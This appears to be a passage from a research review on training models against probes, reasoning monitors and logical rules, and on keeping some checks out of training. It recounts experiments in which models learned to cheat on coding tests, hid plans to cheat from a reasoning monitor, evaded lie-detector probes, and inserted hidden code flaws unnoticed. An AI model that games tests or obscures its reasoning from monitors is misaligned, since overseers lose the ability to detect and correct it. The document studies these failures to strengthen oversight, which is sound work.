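A probe can also misclassify questions after training that never involved it. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies when reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards teaches a model to bluff. One probe estimated whether the answer to a question could be derived, and a positive score meant that it could. In ten runs that ended in collapse, questions without a derivable answer had average scores between +2 and +13, so the old cutoff of zero misclassified the typical one. But questions with a derivable answer scored +22 to +27, and the AUROC was still between 0.92 and 0.99, so a higher cutoff would have separated most questions correctly. Finding that cutoff would take some labelled examples.

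In other cases the probe measured the wrong concept from the start. If researchers fit a "truth" probe only to contexts that call for a truthful answer, the true answer always matches the one the context calls for, and the probe may learn either. In a deceptive context with two possible answers, these are opposites, so a probe that learned the wrong one does worse than guessing. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found near-zero AUROC for probes fitted this way. Probes fitted to a mixture of truthful and deceptive contexts reached 1.000, even on a model that reward training had taught to answer falsely in every rival trial tested. Like the driving network that confused pedestrians with red lights, the first kind of probe was trained on examples that didn't distinguish two concepts.

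### Penalties on written reasoning

The best-known experiment on reasoning monitors is *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI. They trained a language model on coding tasks in which it could cheat, for example by making the tests pass without writing the requested program. During training, they used a monitor to read the model's reasoning and penalised plans to cheat. The model learned to cheat without making it obvious in its reasoning, as *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recounts.

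That post also reports Josh Levy's objection that the monitor saw the model's reasoning but not its actions, such as its code changes, so the model could avoid the penalty just by hiding its plan. Baker and colleagues had limited the monitor on purpose, to isolate the effect of pressure on the reasoning, and they accepted that a monitor would more naturally see everything. If the monitor had seen the actions too, solving the task honestly might have been easier than hiding the cheating in both the reasoning and the actions.

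An experiment at Anthropic gives this some support. Researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to put hidden flaws into code without alerting a monitor. The model learned to use its reasoning to succeed more often when a monitor checked only the final code or only the reasoning, but not when both were monitored.

Google saw the same problem by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts mistakenly covered the model's written reasoning as well. It was a small run and no released model came from it. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

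- Terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Cheating apparently rose by a quarter in the run, but anyone who judged by the model's reasoning would have concluded that it had fallen by more than half. A monitor that caught every shortcut the model mentioned, and no others, would have gone from detecting 89% of all shortcuts to 64%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the monitor would have missed roughly four times as many as before.

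In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed about the same. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but it doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra cheating, which could have come from the rest of the training. The monitor was still somewhat useful, since the reasoning still disclosed nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts at the end. Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

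Training can make a model's reasoning less revealing even when the reward depends only on its outputs. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a 2026 conference paper, describes two ways this can happen. First, a model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start writing safe-looking reasoning too. Second, because the answer follows from the reasoning, safe-looking reasoning may make a safe-looking answer more likely, so training reinforces both. The paper proposes two remedies that reduce the problem.

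### Predicting when the reasoning stays informative

In *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict* (2026), Kaufmann and colleagues offer a way to predict the damage before training. They split the reward into two terms:

total reward = reward for the output + reward for the written reasoning

They then classify the terms by how they relate. If the reasoning that leads to the best-rewarded outputs also scores well on the second term, the terms are *aligned*, and training should make the reasoning easier to monitor. If the second term is unrelated to the first, they are *orthogonal*, and monitoring should be unaffected. If earning the first term requires reasoning that the second penalises, they are *in conflict*, and training should make the reasoning less informative.

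The coding experiment by Baker and colleagues fits the last description. Cheating earned the reward for passing the tests, and planning to cheat helped the model do it, but the monitor penalised the plan. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests that a reward for clear, readable reasoning is closer to orthogonal. A model can usually write clearly whether or not it is cheating.

Kaufmann and colleagues classified a set of training tasks in this way, trained language models on them and measured how well a monitor could still use the models' reasoning. In-conflict rewards reduced monitorability, but they were also hard to optimise, and models often failed to get the full reward. The framework also explains Google's result if shortcuts still earned reward in that run. It requires developers to know in advance which behaviour the output reward favours, but in ordinary training they often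 discover that a task rewards cheating only after a model has cheated.

### The argument over training on detectors

In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, objected to this kind of training because "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He argued that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

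In 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called this kind of training "The Most Forbidden Technique". He would train a model only on its final output, never on how it got there or on the tools that let developers detect misbehavior. He expects training on those tools to destroy that ability where it matters most. Steven Byrnes defends a version of the technique in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, but he also thinks its bad reputation is generally deserved.

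In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda (2026), who works at Google DeepMind, argues that researchers should study what happens when model internals are used in training. He does not argue that companies should train their leading models this way. All alignment training optimises some proxy for good behaviour, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow proxies based on outputs but forbid those based on internals. Some goals may also be easier to specify with internals, such as doing the right thing for the right reason rather than only because the model knows someone is watching.

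He also disputes that training will always break the detector. Gradient descent tends to take the easiest route. If evading the detector is the only way to do well on a task, the detector has to be very robust. If there is also a legitimate way to do well, evading the detector only has to be harder than that. He also doubts that breaking today's detectors would be much of a loss, since he doesn't know of a lie detector he would trust to audit a model.

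Bronson Schoen replied in a comment on the post that developers most need a detector they haven't trained against. He argued that they can still check the reasoning after training on outputs, and the internals after training on the reasoning, but have nothing left to check after training on the internals. Schoen also expects companies to adopt any useful technique unless someone has already proved that it hides misbehaviour, which he considers the wrong burden of proof. Nanda answered that "internals" covers many different tools, and that training against one kind of probe may leave others working.

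The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Nanda accepts the worry about losing the means of audit, and MacDermott's selection argument gives both sides a way to use a detector without training on it. They mainly disagree about how easily training on one detector damages the others, and the evidence has shifted slightly towards Nanda's view. He also expected that regularly refitting a probe during training would push the model to become unreadable to any probe, and that frozen probes would be safer. The results in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* count against this, because the refitted probes improved behaviour and new probes still worked afterwards. However, the models were small and a penalty kept them close to where they started, so Nanda could still be right about longer or harder training.

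### How far the parallel with rules goes

A violation of a logically necessary rule still proves an error after a model has been trained on that rule. Probes and reasoning monitors don't give that guarantee, even before training. Training against a probe may also change its false-alarm rate, because the activations of honest text can shift as well as those of deceptive text. Developers can therefore keep acting on every rule violation after training, but they need new labelled examples before trusting the alarms of a probe they have trained against.

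However, when a model passes the check, rules and frozen probes can fail in the same way. The probe loss went to zero while the models stayed harmful, similar to what happened with the missing sixes under DL2 and semantic loss. Neither result requires deceptive intent, because gradient descent only had to reduce the loss, and the easiest way to do that left the behaviour unchanged.

Researchers can refit a probe that no longer works after training, because the activations often still contain the information it was detecting. A logical rule has no weights to refit, so a model that calls every truck a car will keep passing the consistency check.

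Not every rule keeps a fixed meaning through training. The rule "these two probabilities sum to one" does, because people wrote the two questions. But in a rule about a network's own concepts, such as "pedestrian" in the driving example, only the logical form is exact. The rule relies on something much like a probe, so it needs to be checked against labelled examples, as a probe does.

The figures from the lie-detector experiments don't apply directly to training on logical constraints. Cundy and Gleave found a sharp change when the probe caught about 70% of lies, but their reward was higher for an undetected lie than for the truth. When developers train on a rule, their ordinary loss usually favours right answers, so a rule that detects far fewer than 70% of errors might still help.

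For rules, it is more useful to ask Kaufmann and colleagues' question, whether the rest of the training works against the correction the rule is meant to produce, than to apply any threshold. In the experiment with the missing sixes, the labelled data worked against the correction by teaching the model that nothing was a 6. In the fine-tuning experiment by Calanzone and colleagues, the training facts supported the premises of the rules, so there was no such conflict. Applying the question to rules is an extrapolation, since Kaufmann and colleagues tested their framework only on written reasoning.

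The lesson about exploration probably applies to logical constraints too. A verifier in reinforcement learning gives the model feedback on its own attempts, as the reward model did in the on-policy runs. A constraint loss goes further, because its gradient gives the direction in which to change each output. Having people label the cases that a rule flags is closer to the off-policy runs, since the model learns from fixed examples and can't search for answers that satisfy the rule. It is safer still because the labels are correct, whereas some of Cundy and Gleave's labels marked the lie as the better answer.

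Keeping the model close to its starting point helps only to the extent that the starting model already has the desired behaviour. It worked for honesty because the chat model was already mostly honest and training was making it less so. A vision model that has never learned to recognise a six has no such knowledge to preserve, and a strong drift penalty would make it harder for the model to learn this from the rule.

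## Keeping some rules out of training

One proposal for keeping checks informative is to train on some rules and reserve others, called *held-out constraints*. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues for doing this with detectors of misbehaviour, and the reasoning carries over to rules. Training against a check leaves mainly the bad behaviour that passes it, so running the check again reveals little. A held-out check is useful if it catches most of what the checks used in training miss. But the post also suggests that training on all the checks might still produce good behaviour more often than hidden misbehaviour, if the checks are varied enough.

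A rule left out of the loss is a useful check only if it can fail when the trained rules hold and does fail on errors that the model still makes.

### Rules that follow from the trained ones

Suppose developers train an image classifier on the rules "if P then Q" and "if Q then R", but keep "if P then R" out of training. P could be "this is a spaniel", Q "this is a dog" and R "this is a mammal". The three yes-or-no answers can combine in eight ways, four of which satisfy both trained rules.

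| Spaniel (P) | Dog (Q) | Mammal (R) | "If P then R" | "This is a dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Holds | Holds |
| No | Yes | Yes | Holds | Holds |
| No | No | Yes | Holds | Fails |
| No | No | No | Holds | Fails |

If a model is trained on the rules "if spaniel, then dog" and "if dog, then mammal", reserving "if spaniel, then mammal" adds nothing as an extra check, because it follows from the other two. A model that labels an animal a spaniel but not a mammal must also break a trained rule. It breaks the first if it says the animal is not a dog, and the second if it says the animal is a dog.

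A logic solver can test whether a reserved rule is redundant. Developers give it the trained rules and the negation of the reserved rule, then ask for a combination of answers that satisfies them all. If no such combination exists, the trained rules already imply the reserved rule. Otherwise, the combination it finds is an example of an error that only the reserved rule would catch.

Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* that if one rule entails another, a model satisfies the second with at least as high a probability as the first. So if a model satisfies both trained rules together with probability 0.99, it satisfies "if P then R" with probability at least 0.99, regardless of what it has learned about spaniels.

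"If P then Q" and "if Q then R" together entail "if P then R", but "if P then R" entails neither of them, so it matters which rules developers reserve. If they train on "if P then R" and reserve the other two, a model that calls a spaniel a mammal but not a dog passes the trained rule and fails "if P then Q". Reserving the stronger rules keeps them useful as checks, but the model then trains on the rule that constrains it least.

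Redundancy is easy to overlook among numerical rules. Of the ten forecasting checks in the work by Paleka and colleagues, CONDCOND follows from COND:

- COND for P and Q gives F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q).
- COND for "P and Q" and R gives F(P and Q) × F(R given P and Q) = F(P and Q and R).
- Substituting the first line into the second gives CONDCOND.

A forecaster that satisfies COND exactly on these questions can't fail CONDCOND. If it satisfies COND only approximately, the small errors can add up, and CONDCOND may still flag some of them.

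The solver test also assumes that both rules apply to the same answers. A language model may answer differently when a question's wording changes, so a reworded rule can catch errors even if it is logically redundant. *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (2026) uses this kind of test, training a language model only on "if … then" statements and evaluating it on four logically equivalent reformulations.

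### Rules that fail together

Suppose developers train on "if spaniel, then dog" and reserve "if spaniel, then long-eared". Neither rule entails the other, so the reserved rule passes the solver test. But a model that never predicts "spaniel" satisfies both. In general, a model that labels P false satisfies every rule that begins "if P", however many of them developers reserve. The model that Calanzone and colleagues fine-tuned in the ordinary way tended to label any statement false, so it would pass almost any collection of "if … then" rules.

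At least one reserved rule should therefore require a positive answer for some inputs. For photographs from a dog show, the rule could be "this is a dog", which fails in two of the four rows above. For a balanced set of handwritten digits, it could be that about a tenth of the images are sixes. Such rules require some knowledge of where the inputs came from, but much less information than labeling every image would.

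Richardson and colleagues measure how hard a rule is to satisfy by chance. They count the combinations of yes-or-no answers that satisfy it and define its *informativeness*, in bits, as

−log₂(satisfying combinations ÷ all combinations)

"If P then Q" holds in three of four combinations, which gives 0.42 bits. "If P and Q, then R" holds in seven of eight, which gives 0.19. A rule that exactly one of two statements is true holds in two of four, which gives 1 bit. They also correct a model's score for chance:

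corrected score = (probability that the rule holds − chance) / (1 − chance)

In an earlier example, a model that gave P a probability of 0.3 and Q a probability of 0.1 satisfied "if P then Q" with probability 0.73. This is slightly below the 0.75 expected by chance, so the corrected score is −0.08. But a model that gives P a probability of zero still gets the maximum corrected score of 1, although it has learned nothing about Q. Informativeness therefore can't replace the requirement for a positive answer.

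"Exactly one" rules meet that requirement, because a model can't satisfy them by denying everything. In tests of 12 language models that had not been trained on the rules, Richardson and colleagues found that "if P then Q" held better than chance on 45% to 83% of examples, depending on the model. For the rule that a completion should fit either a statement or its negation, but not both, the range was only 16% to 23%. For "exactly one" rules whose two statements put something in different categories, such as mammal and reptile, it was 49% to 68%.

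Checks can also fail together when none of them is passed vacuously. *EvilGenie* (2025) gave coding agents some visible tests and held others back. In three cases Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote a program that passed both sets without solving the problem in general. Each program relied on a heuristic that worked only because the problem's test cases were badly distributed. The held-out tests had the same weakness, so they couldn't reveal the error.

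### Experiments with reserved constraints

Few experiments have trained a model on some constraints and tested it on others. The closest is in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025), where the constraints are instructions that a short program can check, such as "answer in at most 20 sentences". They used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on the 25 kinds of constraint in IFEval, a popular benchmark, and on 29 new kinds. They kept another 58 kinds for testing, in a benchmark called IFBench. The last row of the table is a test of general answer quality.

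| Score | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (trained constraints) | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench (reserved constraints) | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 |

The model learned something general, since its score on constraints reserved from training rose by 19 points. But failures fell by 59% on the trained constraints and only 26% on the reserved ones, so testing on the trained constraints alone would have overstated the model's improvement.

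The reserved constraints also missed a serious problem. One prompt asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise its profit, and also required certain keywords, highlighted sections and at least 972 words. The trained model repeated the keywords in bold instead of solving the problem. Overall, GPT-4.1 rated the trained model's answers to the underlying tasks worse than the original model's. All 58 reserved constraints concern the form of an answer, so a model can satisfy many of them without giving a useful one. Pyatkin and colleagues tried adding a reward for general quality. The AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score was only 30.

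Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, hold out facts rather than rules. They train with a logical loss on a limited set of facts and test on unseen but similar facts. This shows whether a rule carries over to new cases, but not whether another rule would find the remaining errors. No published experiment appears to have measured how many labelled errors a held-out logical rule catches before and after training on other rules.

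### Reserved detectors can weaken too

The Aether Research post *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* reports a measurement of this kind for detectors. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on coding problems where it could cheat by hard-coding the expected result. They penalised the model when one detector, either a probe or a language model, rated it as suspicious, and tracked how the other detectors responded.

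They distinguish *evasion*, where the model's cheating looks less suspicious to a detector than before, from *degradation*, where the detector separates cheating from honest work less well. Training against a weak language-model monitor seemed to degrade the probes, and training against a probe degraded the language-model monitors. Training against a strong monitor seemed to improve most of the others. In one run against a weak monitor, the model began stating hundreds of times that its code was perfect. A strong monitor not used in training then rated the honest solutions as more suspicious too, and its AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.810.

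The evidence comes from one model, one environment and often few runs, so the individual effects are uncertain. Overall, reserved detectors seemed more prone to evasion than degradation. Developers can often counter evasion by lowering the detector's cutoff, but a yes-or-no rule has no cutoff to lower. However, the rule's false alarms can't increase if every correct output satisfies it.

A high detection rate before training isn't much protection if the model can learn which errors the detector misses. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared real detectors with simulated ones that made random errors. Simulated detectors with 70% or 90% accuracy suppressed cheating at least as well as real ones of the same or higher accuracy, because random errors gave the model no pattern to exploit. A logical rule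 always misses the same kinds of errors, so a rule kept out of training needs to miss different kinds from the rules used in training.

These results bear on the exchange between Bronson Schoen and Neel Nanda about held-out detectors. Schoen wanted developers to reserve an earlier stage of the model's processing, such as its internals, for checking. Nanda thought that some detectors, including activation oracles (language models that answer questions about another model's activations), might survive even training on internals, though he allowed that everything might prove fragile. The Aether experiments give some support to both. Damage spread between quite different detectors, as Schoen would fear, but unevenly, and some detectors improved.

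Logical rules on outputs all test the model's final answers rather than an earlier stage, so a rule kept out of training can be independent of the trained rules only if it requires something different.

In the comments on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a reader asked Nanda why regularly retraining a probe would be riskier than using a frozen one, if a fresh probe had worked after the first round. Nanda answered that repeated retraining puts much more pressure on "the property of being probeable". The evidence so far counts against this for probes, but a similar concern applies to rules. Each time a reserved rule catches something, developers may add that rule to the loss and write a new one. Each addition can correct some errors, but the remaining errors increasingly satisfy every rule anyone has thought of. Developers can instead have people label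 the flagged cases, which avoids penalising the violation directly and keeps the rule in reserve.

### Measuring what a rule still detects

Developers can find out whether the division has worked with a modest number of labels:

1. Before training, label a random sample of outputs as right or wrong, and run every rule on them, both trained and reserved.
2. After training, do the same with the new model's outputs on fresh inputs from the same source.
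3. For each rule, report how many errors it flags and how many it misses per 1,000 outputs, as well as its detection rate.
4. Where the labels show that P is true, report the share of passes in which the model denied P.

The last figure is the share of passes that are vacuous. It must exclude cases where P is false, because the model's prediction that P is false is correct there. In the experiment with the missing sixes, every pass on a six was vacuous under semantic loss, compared with about half under the method of Li and colleagues.

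The detection rate can be misleading without the counts. Suppose a model makes 200 errors per 1,000 outputs. The trained rule and the reserved rule each flag 120 of these errors, including 96 that both rules flag. The table shows two ways the reserved rule's detection rate could fall by half.

| | Errors per 1,000 outputs | Reserved rule flags | Reserved rule misses | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
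| Before training | 200 | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| After training that corrected errors | 80 | 24 | 56 | 30% |
| After training that only hid errors | 200 | 60 | 140 | 30% |

In the second row, training corrected all 120 errors that the trained rule flagged. The reserved rule had also flagged 96 of these, so it now flags only 24 errors. This drop is harmless, and the reserved rule misses fewer errors than before. In the third row, training changed errors so that they pass the trained rule, and 60 of them now pass the reserved rule too.

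Developers can partly predict the second row before training. At that point, the rule chosen for training misses 80 errors, and the reserved rule flags 24 of them, or 30%. That figure is a better guide to how useful the reserved rule will be after training than its overall detection rate of 60%. If the two rules had caught errors independently, the reserved rule would have flagged 48 of the 80, and its detection rate would have stayed at 60% after the same corrections.

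How many labelled errors does it take to notice a fall from 60% to 30%? A standard approximation for comparing two independent samples, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, is

errors needed from each model ≈ 7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

where a and b are the two detection rates. For 0.6 and 0.3 this gives about 40 errors from each model. A model that is wrong 20% of the time produces 40 errors in about 200 outputs, but one that is wrong 8% of the time needs about 500, so successful training makes the measurement more expensive. Forty errors are enough to notice the fall but not to measure it well, since the margin of error on the difference is about 21 percentage points either way. Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% would take about 385 errors from each model.

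For forecasts, the labelled sample has to come from questions that have since been settled. The labels also don't show why an error occurred. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which studies cheating on programming tasks, notes that a program may pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones because of an ordinary mistake. It therefore uses a language model to look for signs of cheating instead of counting every such program as cheating. Similarly, if a reserved rule flags an output that passes the trained rules, the output is wrong, but the model may have made the same mistake before training.

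### Fresh rules and worn-out ones

A reserved rule loses value if developers keep consulting it. According to the Aether post, detectors that degraded tended to do so gradually, so testing a few times during training gives developers a better chance of noticing, but if they adjust the training whenever the results look bad, they start to optimise for the reserved checks. By the bound from Dwork and colleagues, even five pass-or-fail results can multiply the worst-case risk of a misleading result by 32. One compromise is to use some of the reserved rules during training, keep the rest for a single test at the end, and record every use of either set.

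Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to the 25 kinds of constraint in IFEval, a heavily used public benchmark. They report that many leading models, some with only 2 billion parameters, scored above 80% on IFEval, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on new constraints written for the study. Overfitting cannot explain the whole gap, because they deliberately made the new constraints challenging.

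Developers can replace checks that no longer detect errors by generating new ones. Richardson and colleagues generate theirs automatically from knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts. For example, a program can use the facts that a golden retriever is a dog and that dogs are mammals to write a check on whether the model concludes that a golden retriever is a mammal. IFBench, by contrast, is a fixed set that people wrote by hand. *LIFT* (2026) provides both a benchmark and the pipeline that produces it, so developers can make more constraints when the existing ones stop detecting errors.

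How much a fresh check helps depends on what is new about it. New examples of the same rule won't expose a model that makes the same mistake consistently. New values can help a little. Pyatkin and colleagues trained a model on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested it on limits of 1 to 20. It did worse than a model trained on the same range as the test, but training on a wider range removed that disadvantage. A new kind of rule is the most demanding test, unless developers also train on the output of the same generator.

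Generated rules can also be false, and a false rule flags correct answers. A solver can detect when a new rule contradicts the trusted ones, but it can't determine whether the rule is true. Richardson and colleagues had a language model filter their examples and then checked a random 50 by hand.

### When compliance is the goal

A model can't learn from a rule that is kept out of its training. Keeping a rule out is therefore a poor choice when breaking it is harmful in itself, not just a sign of some other error. For example, a hospital might require that a system never recommend more than a fixed daily dose of a drug. Training the system to respect that limit makes the limit less useful for finding other mistakes, but preventing overdoses matters more.

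A penalty in the loss doesn't guarantee compliance, so a hard limit also belongs in the step that produces the output. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) compares semantic loss, which only penalises violations, with a method that builds the rules into the prediction. Without either, the network was consistent with the rules less than 70% of the time on seven of 18 tasks, and only 11% on sudoku. Adding semantic loss hardly changed accuracy on average, but it raised the F1 score on sudoku by 0.11 to 0.15. Training on a rule can improve the answers as well as their compliance, especially when the rule leaves few possibilities open.

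Enforcing a dose limit can hide the fact that the dose is still wrong. If the right dose is 50 milligrams, the limit is 500 and the system proposes 900, capping the dose at 500 makes it compliant but still ten times too high. The hospital should therefore log the original proposal and send it for review, because a proposal above the limit still proves that the system made a mistake.

A limit with a condition needs more care, because a system can satisfy "if the patient is a child, give at most half the adult dose" by treating a child as an adult. The hospital can prevent this by taking the patient's age from the medical record rather than from the system.
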